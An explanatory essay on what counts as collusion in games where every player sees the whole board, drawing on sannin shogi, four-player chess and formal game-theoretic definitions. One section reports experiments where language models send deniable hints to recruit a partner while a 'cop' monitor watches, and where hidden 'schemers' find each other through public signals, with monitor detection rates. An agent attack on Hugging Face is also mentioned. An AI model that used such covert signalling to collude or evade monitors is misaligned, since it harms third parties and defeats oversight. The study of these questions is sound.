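# Non-collusive policies in games where every agent sees the whole board: what counts as collusion and whether it can be detected

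## What a fully visible board reveals and what it leaves hidden

In game theory and economics, collusion is joint conduct by which some participants in a contest or market benefit themselves at others' expense. The familiar cases involve secrets, such as firms that agree on prices in private or card players who signal their hands to a partner. Collusion can also occur when all the players see the whole state of the game, as in versions of chess for three or four players. A non-collusive policy is, roughly, a way of playing that involves no such conduct. This is hard to define exactly because players who have arranged nothing often have good reasons to attack the same opponent, and their moves may look the same as those of players who are colluding.

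Sannin shogi is a Japanese relative of chess for three players. Tanigasaki Jisuke invented it around 1930 for a hexagonal board of 127 cells, according to The Chess Variant Pages' *Kokusai Sannin Shogi*. The players, First, Middle and Last, move in that order. Suppose Middle checks First's king with a bishop, and Last then advances a pawn to attack First's rook. No single move by First can both answer the check and save the rook. Did Middle and Last collude?

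The rules of sannin shogi, which a contributor copied from a magazine article onto Wikipedia's *Talk:Sannin shogi*, contain a test for collusion. When two players in turn make separate threats against the third, so that the third must lose material, the two attackers automatically become allies, whatever they intended. They can't withdraw from the alliance, their pieces can no longer promote, each loses if the other is checkmated, and the third player's king immediately becomes a far stronger piece. A move that directly defends against someone else's threat does not count towards an alliance, even if it also attacks the third player, so a player with a visible reason of its own is not presumed to be colluding. The test is deliberately crude and ignores later moves, even where they would show that the third player loses nothing in the end.

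Most games have no such test, so the two moves could have several explanations. Middle and Last may have agreed beforehand to eliminate First, or Middle may have seen a good check and Last may have taken advantage of a player in trouble. Peter Aronson described the general difficulty with three-player chess in a message published by Duniho, the inventor of a family of hexagonal shogi variants. Two players can gang up on the third and then fight each other, or one can sit out while the others fight and then beat the damaged winner, and neither course requires the players to communicate.

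### Policies, payoffs and equilibrium

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation a player can observe, the probability of each action the player may take. For example, part of a chess policy might be "When in check, retreat the king with probability 0.7 and block with probability 0.3." *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) writes a policy as a function $\pi: S \to \Delta(A)$, from states to probability distributions over actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also lets the policy depend on the whole history of play. This difference matters for alliances because a player whose policy depends only on the current position cannot repay a favour or punish a betrayal unless the position shows who did what.

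A joint policy lists one policy for each player, which in the shogi example means one each for First, Middle and Last. If the players choose independently, the probability of a combination of simultaneous moves after any given history is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves. Partners who coordinate through a private signal can break this rule.

A payoff is a number measuring how well a player did, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because policies may involve chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages over all the ways the game could go, weighted by probability. We write $U_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff under the joint policy $\pi$.

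A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no single player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$,

$$U_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else, held fixed. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Other games have several. If two players earn 10 each for naming the same letter, A or B, and nothing otherwise, then both naming A is an equilibrium, so is both naming B, and so is each of them tossing a coin, which earns them only 5 on average.

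Players in equilibrium can still be colluding, even though each is only doing the best it can given the others. Albrecht and colleagues describe results known as folk theorems, which concern games that go on indefinitely between far-sighted players. In these games, threats of punishment can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least the amount the others could hold it down to. The payoffs from an alliance against one player can meet that condition.

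Full observability means that every player sees the current state and all past actions. In chess, for example, both players can see that a bishop attacks a rook, and both saw the moves that put the bishop there.

### What visibility removes

Cheating at bridge or poker usually means passing private information about the state of the game to a partner. For example, a bridge player might tap out a suit, or a poker player might tell a partner which cards he folded. The signal is valuable because the partner could not otherwise know this. Albrecht and colleagues use card games as an example of the wider class of games in which each player observes only part of the state.

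When the whole board is visible, players cannot collude by sharing hidden information about the position, because there is none. Last learns nothing if Middle reveals where First's rook stands, since Last can already see it. Captured pieces, which a player in sannin shogi may later return to the board under their own control, also lie in the open beside it. An investigator therefore need not ask whether a player acted on knowledge of the position that it should not have had.

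Players who see the whole board may still differ in how well they understand it. The tree of possible continuations is far too large to search completely, as *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) points out, so programs must estimate what a position is worth. A strong player could therefore privately pass a good estimate, or a good move, to a weak one. In the formal model that Albrecht and colleagues use, a message is an action that leaves the state of the game unchanged, and under full observability every player receives it. Real players, however, can talk privately even when everyone sees the board.

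### What stays hidden

A fully visible board can still leave the players' aims hidden. Game theorists commonly assume that all players know one another's payoffs, but Albrecht and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption from full observability, and one that often fails in practice. For example, Last may want to win, finish second, or see First lose.

How much depends on the assumed aims is easy to see from two standard methods that Cohen-Solal compares. A program that uses the method called Max^n assumes that every player maximises its own payoff. A program that uses the method called Paranoid assumes that all the opponents have formed a coalition against the player whose move it is choosing. Let First choose between holding its position and advancing, and let Middle have two replies to the advance, with these final scores:

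| Line of play | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First holds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First advances, Middle defends | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| First advances, Middle counterattacks | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Under Max^n, First expects Middle to defend, because Middle scores 4 by defending and 3 by counterattacking, so First advances for a score of 5. Under Paranoid, First expects Middle to counterattack, which would leave First with 1, so First holds. Both calculations use the same board and scores.

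Now suppose First advances and Middle does counterattack. Middle gives up one point, First loses four and Last gains five. An observer has grounds for suspicion, but a promise to Last, a grudge against First or a miscalculation would each produce the same move. If the two replies had been worth the same to Middle, it could have favoured Last without giving up any points, and the observer would not have even the sacrifice as evidence. Cohen-Solal lists the effect of such tie-breaking among the things that make games for more than two players hard to analyse. An observer who looks for sacrifices will also miss this kind of favouritism, because a player who breaks every tie in a friend's favour never makes a move that is bad for itself.

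The board also doesn't show agreements made before the game. In sannin shogi, two players may publicly declare an alliance before play begins. If players make the same agreement privately, the starting position and legal moves don't change.

The board also doesn't show who controls the pieces. On an internet server, one person may occupy two of the three seats under different names, so that Middle and Last are really one player controlling both armies. Two copies of the same program raise a related doubt, because each may be able to predict the other's replies even if they have never exchanged a message.

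The last hidden item is a player's planned later moves. A policy covers every situation that could arise, while the record of a game contains only those that did. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Three-Gambler Ruin Game* (2024) describes a game in which three gamblers choose whom to play against in each round. In one variant, a gambler who cannot win prefers to go bankrupt as late as possible. Gamblers 1 and 2 might both target gambler 3. To maintain the alliance, gambler 1 plans to keep choosing gambler 3 as long as gambler 2 does, and to choose gambler 2 in every later round if gambler 2 defects even once. The paper presents this as a preliminary idea and leaves the full analysis for later. If the threat works, gambler 1 never carries it out, and the record shows only that both gamblers kept choosing gambler 3. The record would be the same if each had independently thought gambler 3 was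 the easier opponent.

### Why collusion needs a third party

Whether players have anything to collude about depends on how their payoffs relate. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff, as in the game of naming the same letter. In a competitive, or zero-sum, game such as rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is a loss elsewhere. Mixed, or general-sum, games have neither restriction. In the best-known mixed game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 5, so each has a reason to defect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also starts from incentives when it divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion differs from the other two because the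 colluders coordinate successfully and the harm falls on somebody else.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains from a change in the joint policy, the other loses, so no change can benefit both. Albrecht and colleagues set out the minimax theorem for finite games. Let $L = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the highest payoff the first player can secure whatever the opponent does, and let $H = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold it. By the theorem, $L = H$, and this common number is the value of the game. Each player can therefore secure its share without the other's cooperation. This holds for the game taken by itself. A chess player may lose on purpose for a bribe or to help a friend in the standings, but the players' payoffs then depend on more than the single game, and the larger game that includes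 the bribe or the tournament is no longer a two-player zero-sum one.

The guarantee no longer holds with a third player, because two players can raise their joint share by lowering the third's, even though all three payoffs still add up to a constant. The game is purely competitive for the group as a whole but mixed for any pair, who have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, alliances are possible in principle in every zero-sum game with more than two players.

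*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies a small three-player game called Matching. The players simultaneously choose one of two actions. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The payoffs sum to 1 instead of 0, which makes no strategic difference. Hughes and colleagues fixed one player on a single action and let two simple learning agents train against it. The pair could have earned 1/2 each by both choosing the opposite action. Unless they started out choosing it, they learned to copy the fixed player and earned 1/3, because an agent that switches without its partner gets nothing. In 1,000 randomly generated three-player games of similar form, 54 per cent contained a dilemma of this general kind for some fixed behaviour of the third player.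 Openings for an alliance are therefore common in such games, and independent learners of this type can miss them, though this is weak evidence about agents that can talk or plan.

In the same game, a secret agreement can be valuable even when everything else is visible. If all three players toss their own fair coins, each earns 1/3 on average. If two of them instead follow one shared coin, hidden from the third, they always match each other. The third player matches them half the time whatever it chooses, so its average falls to 1/6 while each partner's rises to 5/12. If the partners randomise separately, a third player who knows their probabilities can still average at least 1/3. *Sychronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) identifies a class of symmetric three-player games in which a synchronised coalition can push the third player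 below its ordinary value but an unsynchronised one cannot. A single round would not expose the partners, because separate coins also agree half the time.

Whether Middle and Last's joint attack was collusion is therefore a separate question from whether an observer who saw only the moves could tell. Collusion might require an agreement, an intention, or simply that both gained and First lost. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, offers a general formal definition with weak and strong forms. Neither form requires secrecy or intent, according to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). Organisers of four-player chess, by contrast, allow cooperation but forbid prearrangement, so under their rule two games with identical moves can differ in whether anyone cheated.

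## A definition based on who gains and who loses

A rule against prearrangement is hard to apply to a program that taught itself to play, because it may be unclear what in its training would count as an agreement. In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition of collusion between learning agents that depends only on how well each player does. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the players arranged their way of playing by telephone, fell into it by habit or arrived at it separately.

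Foxabbott and colleagues start from the everyday idea of collusion, which has three parts: the colluders secretly agree to violate the rules or normal behaviour of some setting, they intend to work together for mutual benefit, and at least two of them benefit while at least one victim loses. The formal definition keeps only the third part. Rose, Cullen and colleagues explain why in their summary of the proposal in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. The definition omits secrecy because open partners harm the victim as much as secret ones. It omits intention because Foxabbott and colleagues did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions, and because the harm is the same without them. However, one reader, replying to the LessWrong post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, insisted that the word "collusion" means a secret agreement.

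The formal version covers partially observable stochastic games. In these games the players act repeatedly, chance may affect what happens next, and each player may see only part of the state. Games with a fully visible board are a special case. Let $\pi$ be the baseline joint policy and $\pi'$ the joint policy under suspicion. Choose a group $C$ of at least two colluders and a separate group $V$ of at least one victim. Then $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to $\pi$ if

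$$U_j(\pi') > U_j(\pi) \text{ for every } j \in C \quad\text{and}\quad U_i(\pi') < U_i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

It is strongly collusive if both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also Nash equilibria. Players outside both groups may gain, lose or stay as they were.

Because $\pi'$ is an equilibrium, no colluder can do better by quitting alone, so the arrangement holds without anyone enforcing it. Since $\pi$ must also be an equilibrium, self-interested players could have sustained the outcome that was better for the victims. The definition requires at least three players, though one of them may be somebody outside the game, such as a customer or a tournament rival.

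### A game of taking and passing

A small game from Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, shows how the definition works. Two players, B and C, start with 40 points each. Each chooses Take or Pass without seeing the other's choice, and an attempt to take costs 10 points. If both choose Take, they remove 100 points from a third player, A, and share them equally. If only one of them does, that player loses the 10 points and A loses nothing. A has no moves. Suppose that A starts with 150 points. The final scores, in the order B, C, A, are then:

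| | C takes | C passes |
|---|---|---|
| **B takes** | 80, 80, 50 | 30, 40, 150 |
| **B passes** | 40, 30, 150 | 40, 40, 150 |

Relative to both-pass, both-take is weakly collusive because it raises B and C from 40 to 80 each and lowers A from 150 to 50. It is also strongly collusive, because both joint policies are equilibria. B or C would drop from 80 to 40 by switching alone from both-take to Pass, and from 40 to 30 by switching alone from both-pass to Take, while A has nothing to switch to. The size of A's holding makes no difference as long as it covers the 100 points.

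Weak collusion without strong collusion is also possible here. If B and C each take half the time, choosing independently, they average 47.5 points each and A averages 125, so B and C gain and A loses. But this is not an equilibrium, because either of them could average 55 by always taking while the other still takes half the time.

If B takes and C passes, B has acted exactly as it does in the collusive case, but A is unharmed and B loses 10 points. Because the definition depends only on results, a failed attempt to collude like this one does not count as collusion.

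The same game illustrates how one might prevent collusion. Foxabbott and colleagues try to prevent it by changing the game, and they report theoretical and experimental results showing that three such interventions are effective. Hammond and colleagues describe the approach as changing the players' actions, observations or rewards, and add that the work tried only a small number of interventions in toy games. (Hammond is an author of both papers.) In take-or-pass, one could remove the Take option, stop B and C from exchanging messages, or deduct more points for each attempt. If each attempt deducts $c$ points, taking is worthwhile only when the partner takes with probability greater than $c/50$. At the original deduction of 10, B needs to think there is more than a one-in-five chance that C will take. At 40 the chance must be more than four in five, and above 50 taking isn't worthwhile even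 if the partner is certain to take. Both-take remains an equilibrium at a deduction of 40, but players who can't talk to each other are less likely to reach it.

### Hints that a partner understands

B should take only if C is likely to take too, so B has a reason to tell C its plan. Kaushik and colleagues used the game to study what happens when a fourth player, the cop, can also read B's message to C. The cop does not see whether B takes, but can deduct up to 35 points from B. Even after the full deduction, a successful joint take leaves B with 45 points, more than the 40 from passing.

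A clear message from B risks a large deduction, but an obscure one may not persuade C. If C responds by taking with probability $p$ and the cop deducts $d$ points, B expects $30 + 50p - d$ from sending the message and taking. This exceeds the 40 B gets by staying quiet only if $50p > 10 + d$. If C takes four times out of five, for example, B gains by sending the message as long as the deduction is below 30. B therefore does best with a message that is convincing enough for C to act on but not convincing enough for the cop to punish heavily.

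Kaushik and colleagues had language models play B, C and the cop. The main models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the simplest experiment, B chose between a direct proposal to take, a direct proposal to pass and a vague hint. They tested 21 hints, with 30 trials each. With no cop, all three models almost always proposed taking outright. With a cop, Gemini shifted most towards hinting and Claude shifted less, while GPT-5.1 sometimes hinted but also shifted towards proposing to pass. The hints worked on C nearly as well as direct proposals did, and B lost less by using them.

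To test whether C took simply because the scores made it attractive, the researchers removed the hint and left the scores and the cop in place. C then took much less often. In its written reasoning, the cop identified the hint as an attempt to collude in 81 to 99 per cent of traces, and when it held back, it cited the hint's deniability. C read the same hint as a proposal to take in 74 to 83 per cent of traces and treated that as enough to act on. If these stated reasons are the real ones, the main difference between C and the cop was that the cop wanted to be surer before acting.

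The models were worse at inventing hints. A separate model scored the directness of B's own messages from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an indirect suggestion to take. When Gemini intended to take, none of its messages scored 4 or below. Claude produced nine such messages in 50 trials. GPT-5.1 intended to take in only 17 of 50 trials and produced one. Over 50 rounds with feedback, Claude and Gemini became less direct and earned more, while GPT-5.1's earnings hardly changed. The researchers had told B to look for wording that drew a low deduction and still recruited C, so the result is evidence of what the models can learn to do when asked, but little evidence of what they would do unprompted.

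In the game, B at least knows that C is the partner to persuade. In another experiment the researchers placed two "schemers" among three, five or seven agents discussing a payments project on a simulated workplace channel. Neither schemer knew who the other was, or whether there was another at all. Everything they said was public, and they succeeded if each privately named the other within 15 rounds. Some schemers received advice to use deniable signals, and others had to work out a method themselves. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 trials:

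| | Success without advice (3, 5, 7 agents) | Success with advice (3, 5, 7 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70%, 43%, 37% | 93%, 57%, 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 90%, 83%, 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 43%, 13%, 3% |
| Random guessing | 25%, 6%, 3% | 25%, 6%, 3% |

Successful schemers repeated distinctive terms, kept returning to one topic, or proposed arrangements that needed two people, and they watched for anyone who responded. Monitoring models that read the public messages caught 17 to 45 per cent of the successful pairs that Gemini formed without advice, at a threshold that wrongly accused 5 per cent of ordinary agents. When the monitors were given descriptions of the schemers' methods from other trials, they caught 27 to 54 per cent. The experimental environment is artificial, and Kaushik and colleagues caution that the comparison between models reflects only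 one point in time.

None of the schemers in this experiment colluded under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, because finding a partner doesn't by itself change anyone's score. An organiser who wants to stop collusion early would care about the search for a partner, but a definition based on gains and losses applies only to what the partners do afterwards.

### Whether a single policy can be non-collusive

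The definition applies to joint policies, but the developer of a game-playing program usually controls only one player and may want to call that player's policy non-collusive. This could mean two things. The policy might be non-collusive with particular partners, meaning that the joint policy they form does not make this player a colluder. Or it might be non-collusive with all partners, meaning that no partners could form a collusive joint policy with it.

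Take-or-pass shows how much these differ. Suppose B takes with probability $p$ and C independently takes with probability $q$. Compared with both passing, B gains $10p(5q - 1)$ points on average, C gains $10q(5p - 1)$, and A loses $100pq$. B and C both gain exactly when $p$ and $q$ are each greater than one fifth.

If C never takes, then any policy B has is non-collusive with C, even always taking. That is a weak assurance, because a B that always takes would collude as soon as it met a willing partner. A policy that takes only after a suitable hint is more troublesome. Tested with partners who never hint, it passes every time, and its record matches that of a player who would never take from anyone.

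B is non-collusive with all partners if it takes no more than one time in five. This is a much stronger assurance, but it doesn't protect A completely. If B takes exactly one time in five while C always takes, B averages 48 points, C averages 40 and A averages 130. A loses 20 points, but this isn't collusion under the definition, because two players must gain and C only breaks even. B can guarantee that A loses nothing only by never taking.

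In games where the victim also makes choices, the condition about all partners is too demanding. Suppose three equally good sannin shogi players each win a third of their games, until First becomes careless and wins only 10 per cent, while Middle and Last win 45 per cent each. Middle and Last have not changed how they play, but the new joint policy is weakly collusive relative to the old one because they gain and First loses. A policy that takes advantage of mistakes will therefore fail the test with some set of opponents, even if it plays innocently. The strong definition avoids this result because the new joint policy is not an equilibrium, since First could do better by taking more care. Another remedy is to keep the victim's policy the same in both joint policies, so that only harm from changes in the suspected colluders' play counts.

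A policy can also look the same in collusive and non-collusive play. In the game of Matching, where the odd one out gets nothing, two partners who follow one hidden coin both gain at the third player's expense. If the hidden coin counts as something both partners can observe in the game, neither gains by ignoring it, so the partners are strongly collusive relative to separate coins. But each partner chooses each action half the time, so one partner's choices alone look exactly like an honest player's. To call the policy non-collusive, one must also know that its coin is private.

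The useful claim for a developer is probably somewhere between the two readings. The developer would name a set of partners, such as copies of the program, independently trained rivals and players who send it hints, and show that the policy doesn't collude with any of them against a competent victim. The claim's value would depend on which partners were chosen, and it would still need a baseline.

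### The choice of baseline

Whether both-take counts as collusion depends on the joint policy it is compared with. Here are five candidates:

| Baseline | B, C, A at the baseline | Is both-take weakly collusive? | Is it strongly collusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40, 40, 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Each takes one time in five | 40, 40, 146 | Yes | Yes |
| Each takes half the time | 47.5, 47.5, 125 | Yes | No |
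| Only B takes | 30, 40, 150 | Yes | No |
| Both take | 80, 80, 50 | No | No |

The case in the last row could easily arise in practice. Suppose B and C have been colluding to take from A for a year, and an investigator uses last year's results as normal play. Those results already include the effects of collusion, so this year's are no better for B and C and no worse for A, and the investigator finds nothing.

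Economists who study repeated games often use the equilibrium of a single round as the baseline. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses this baseline and counts agents as colluding when they keep their payoffs above it while some third party falls below it. The formal definition also involves a punishment scheme, a planned course of play together with a planned response to anyone who departs from it. The single-round baseline works well if the round has only one equilibrium. Take-or-pass has three: both-pass, both-take, and one in which each player takes one time in five. If the baseline is both-take, B and C get no more than the baseline by taking, so they are not colluding under this definition.

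*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also uses the equilibrium of a single round as its baseline, but doesn't require that anyone be harmed. Two learning programs collude if both earn more than they would in that equilibrium. Two programs that learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would qualify, but Foxabbott and colleagues would find no collusion there because nobody is worse off. The difference matters less in a market, where customers pay for the sellers' gains, but someone still has to decide whether to count the customers as players.

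The baseline can also come from the purpose of the system. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the designer intended and benefits the colluders at others' expense. Applying this definition to take-or-pass requires asking the designer whether agents are meant to take. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to work as a team, measures regret, the gap between the payoff obtained and the payoff of a stated better alternative. The moves alone do not determine which of these baselines to use.

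The baseline matters just as much for the sannin shogi players who attacked First in turn. A sensible baseline would be three strong players who each play only for themselves. If Middle and Last would still have given check and attacked the rook, First has lost nothing relative to that baseline. If independent players would have left First alone, the same two moves are weakly collusive, provided both attackers improved their chances. So even a definition that doesn't mention agreements depends on a judgement about what players would have done without an agreement, and in a game too large to search completely, that judgement can only be an estimate.

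### Harmful actions in place of payoffs

Rose and colleagues think a definition of collusion should not start from payoffs. To say that colluders gain and victims lose, one must know each agent's utility, meaning the quantity it is trying to increase, and a language model may not have a consistent one. They conclude that the definition reintroduces intention, which it was supposed to leave out. Nash equilibrium raises the same problem because it describes what agents would do if they pursued their utilities rationally.

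They give the example of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. No agent ended up worse off, and it is not obvious that any ended up better off, except by the standard of the goals OpenAI had set for them. The harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not one of the agents.

This objection is weaker for board games, where the rules assign the scores and one can compare them without believing that the players want anything. A score may not measure what a player wants, but it is public and the same for every observer. The objection is stronger in the Hugging Face case. One could add the company as a player with no moves, like A in take-or-pass, but someone would then have to put numbers on the company's loss and the agents' gain, and it is hard to see where the number for the agents' gain would come from.

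Another complaint is that the definition gives each player one role for the whole game, while real players change sides. Suppose three players play three rounds of a variation on take-or-pass, with a different victim each round and the other two taking. In each round, the takers gain 40 points each and the victim loses 100. After three rounds, every player has gained 40 twice and lost 100 once, and is 20 points worse off than if nobody had taken. Under the definition, there was collusion in every round, but not over the whole game, because nobody gained overall.

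Finally, Rose and colleagues object that the definition leaves out communication. In their view, agents who act together without communicating in any way are just coordinating or cooperating. Two strangers who each decide to take without communicating are strongly collusive under the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues, but not under that of Rose and colleagues.

Their replacement says that a group of at least two agents colludes at a given time if it meets three conditions:

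- **Communication.** All members of the group have communicated with one another by that time. They may have done so through intermediaries, or by observing one another's past actions.
- **Harmful action.** The communication leads every member to take an action that counts as harmful.
- **Causality.** For each member there is some communication without which it would not have taken the harmful action.

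The hints in take-or-pass come close to meeting all three conditions. B hints and C takes, and removing the hint made C take far less often, which is the kind of evidence the causality condition requires. C never answers, though, so a one-way message has to count as communication between the two.

Researchers can delete a message and rerun an experiment, but an investigator with a record of real events usually can't. Rose and colleagues therefore drop the causality condition in their own work and require only that communication and harmful action go together in the data. They mention an intermediate option, checking whether earlier communication helps predict later harmful actions. Both substitutes can mislead, because communication and harm will still appear together if two agents talk constantly about their work and each would have done the harmful thing anyway.

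Removing payoffs also creates a problem, because someone outside the game must now say which actions are harmful. In their formal model, each acting agent has two options, a "self-interested" collusive action and a "socially beneficial" one, and the platform's operator or another outside party decides which is which. This is reasonable for a committee of agents reviewing computer code, where approving a known fault is plainly wrong, but it suits a competitive game badly. In their simplified version, an innocent action must leave no party worse off. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss, so every useful move would count as harmful. The organiser of a chess tournament would have to separate ordinary harm, such as capturing a rook, from illegitimate harm, such as capturing it on behalf of a friend, and would therefore face the baseline problem again at every move.

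### Whether watching the board is communication

The communication condition counts observing other agents' past actions as communication. Rose and colleagues wrote it for agents that learn what the others have done only through messages and some shared instructions, so in their setting it can separate agents who are in contact from agents who are not. On a fully visible board it can't, because once every player has moved, everyone has observed everyone else, and any group of players meets the condition, even one that contains the victim. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* instead describes agents that adapt to one another's behaviour as coordinating tacitly, without direct communication.

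If watching counts, the weaker definition can hardly separate collusion from ordinary play on a visible board. It counts two players' harmful actions as collusion whenever those actions correlate with what the players have seen, and in chess almost every move is a response to earlier ones. Restoring the causality condition only partly solves this problem. If Middle had not given check with its bishop, First would have had time to save its rook, and Last might not have attacked it. Middle's move therefore caused Last's, and the two players meet the condition even if Last was just taking advantage of a player in trouble.

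Middle's move changes the position, and it may also signal something to Last, for instance that Middle is keeping its side of a bargain. Only the signal resembles communication in the ordinary sense. To isolate it, a researcher would have to keep the position the same and change how it came about. If Last would attack the rook whoever had created the position, then Middle's move mattered only because it changed the board. If Last attacks only when Middle has just helped, Last is also responding to Middle's conduct. If Last is a program, a researcher can set up both histories and compare its replies, but the record of a single game contains only one of those histories.

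## Four-player chess: cooperation allowed, prearrangement forbidden

Chess.com offers a four-player game on an ordinary chessboard with three extra rows on each side. Red, Blue, Yellow and Green take turns in that order around the board, so Red faces Yellow and Blue faces Green. In the free-for-all version, everyone plays alone. Players score points for capturing pieces, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, and 20 for a checkmate. The game ends when three players are out, and whoever has the most points wins, even if someone else survived longer. According to the site's help page, *4 Player Chess (4PC)*, only the finishing order affects players' ratings.

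Two players often gang up on a third, and the victims often complain. Chess.com lets players form alliances during a game but forbids arranging them beforehand or through chat. It has no equivalent of the sannin shogi rule that turns two successive threats into an alliance. Another help page, *Two players in 4 player chess FFA teamed up on me!*, says unplanned cooperation is treated differently from prearranged cooperation because it is always risky, since the other player may betray you. Players break the rule if they try to get into games together and then consistently help each other.

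Chat is restricted much more than moves are. Under the rules of conduct that GDII posted in *Rules & Reporting*, a player may not beg for points, offer them, suggest a good move or reveal an intention, for instance by promising not to take someone's queen. A moderator, VAOhlman, adds that a player who is angry with Red may attack Red for the rest of the game but may not announce it, because the others would benefit from knowing. Players may therefore signal cooperation only through their moves, for example by repeatedly leaving Red's queen alone in the hope that Red notices.

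### Why opposite players help each other

The shape of the board gives opposite players a reason to cooperate early. As the moderator GustavKlimtPaints explains in *But is it teaming?*, the player across from you can hardly threaten you at first. That player's knights are far away, the bishops would have to zigzag through hostile territory, and the rooks are stuck behind other pieces. Most early threats come from the players on your left and right.

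Red and Yellow therefore have little to fear from each other, and both sit next to Blue and Green. The order of moves also helps Red and Yellow, because after Blue moves, Yellow, Green and Red all move before Blue can reply. If Yellow checks Blue's king, Red may be able to capture one of Blue's pieces while Blue is still in check. Red has good reason to take this opportunity, even though Yellow created it.

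Players have less reason to cooperate as the game goes on. Once Blue and Green are out, Red and Yellow have only each other to fight, and only one of them can finish first, so each wants to keep the alliance until just before the other would break it.

### Attacking without an agreement

A small game captures the early part of this. Red and Yellow each decide whether to attack Blue or hold, without seeing the other's decision. Blue has no decision to make, and Green stays out of it. The payoffs, in the order Red, Yellow, Blue, are:

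| | Yellow attacks | Yellow holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Red attacks** | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| **Red holds** | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

If Yellow attacks, Red gets 3 by attacking and 1 by holding. If Yellow holds, Red gets 2 by attacking and 1 by holding. Red should therefore attack whatever Yellow does, and likewise Yellow should attack whatever Red does. They have no reason to communicate first, unlike B in take-or-pass, who lost 10 points by taking alone and so had a reason to send C a message before taking.

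The joint attack is still weakly collusive relative to both players holding, because Red and Yellow rise from 1 to 3 and Blue falls from 2 to 0. It isn't strongly collusive, because both holding is not an equilibrium. Either player would gain by attacking. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* also wouldn't classify the attack as collusive, because its baseline is the equilibrium of a single round. The joint attack is that equilibrium, so Blue's drop to 0 doesn't count as harm.

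The weak definition is very demanding here. If Red attacks with probability $p$ and Yellow independently attacks with probability $q$, their average payoffs are $1 + p + pq$ and $1 + q + pq$, and Blue's is $2 - p - q$. Whenever $p$ and $q$ are above zero, Red and Yellow both gain compared with holding. Never attacking is therefore Red's only policy that is non-collusive with all partners. Under that policy, Red gives up one point if Yellow holds and two if Yellow attacks, and it would be odd to call Red a colluder for attacking to gain them.

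Under the strong definition, Red may attack, and may also telephone Yellow the night before to arrange the attack, since the call doesn't change any payoffs. Chess.com would forbid this. The call harms nobody in this round, because both players would have attacked anyway, but it could do harm later if they also agreed not to take each other's queens when each would otherwise have done so.

### Agreements that nobody wants to break

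Nash equilibrium considers only what one player could gain by changing policy alone, while collusion involves at least two. Aumann (1959), in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, introduced a stricter condition called strong equilibrium. A joint policy is a strong equilibrium if no group can change its policies together, with everyone else's held fixed, so that every member of the group gains. In symbols, for every group $S$ and every alternative joint policy $\tau_S$ for that group, there is some member $i$ with

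$$U_i(\tau_S, \pi_{-S}) \le U_i(\pi).$$

The joint attack on Blue is a strong equilibrium, because Red and Yellow already have the highest payoffs in the table. In take-or-pass, both-take is also a strong equilibrium, but both-pass is only an ordinary one, because B and C both gain by switching to both-take together.

So the strong equilibrium test rejects the innocent outcome in take-or-pass and accepts the collusive one. No group can gain by colluding further in a strong equilibrium, but this may be because the colluders have already taken all they can. The test is more useful to the designer of a game. If players would be in a strong equilibrium when they behave as the designer intends, no group can gain from an arrangement, and the designer doesn't need to look for one.

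Many games have no strong equilibrium. In Matching, the three-player game in which the odd one out gets nothing, any two players can earn at least 5/12 each by both choosing the action that the third chooses less often. Two players who were both earning less would switch together, so in a strong equilibrium at least two players must earn 5/12 or more, which leaves at most 1/6 for the third. But if the other two randomise separately, the third can always average at least 1/3 by responding well, so Matching has no strong equilibrium. The same problem can arise when players move in turn on a visible board. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, Aumann (1960) studied endless repetitions of such games and treated a strong equilibrium of the repeated game as a steady state, which no group would want to leave. He noted that some of these games have no such steady state.

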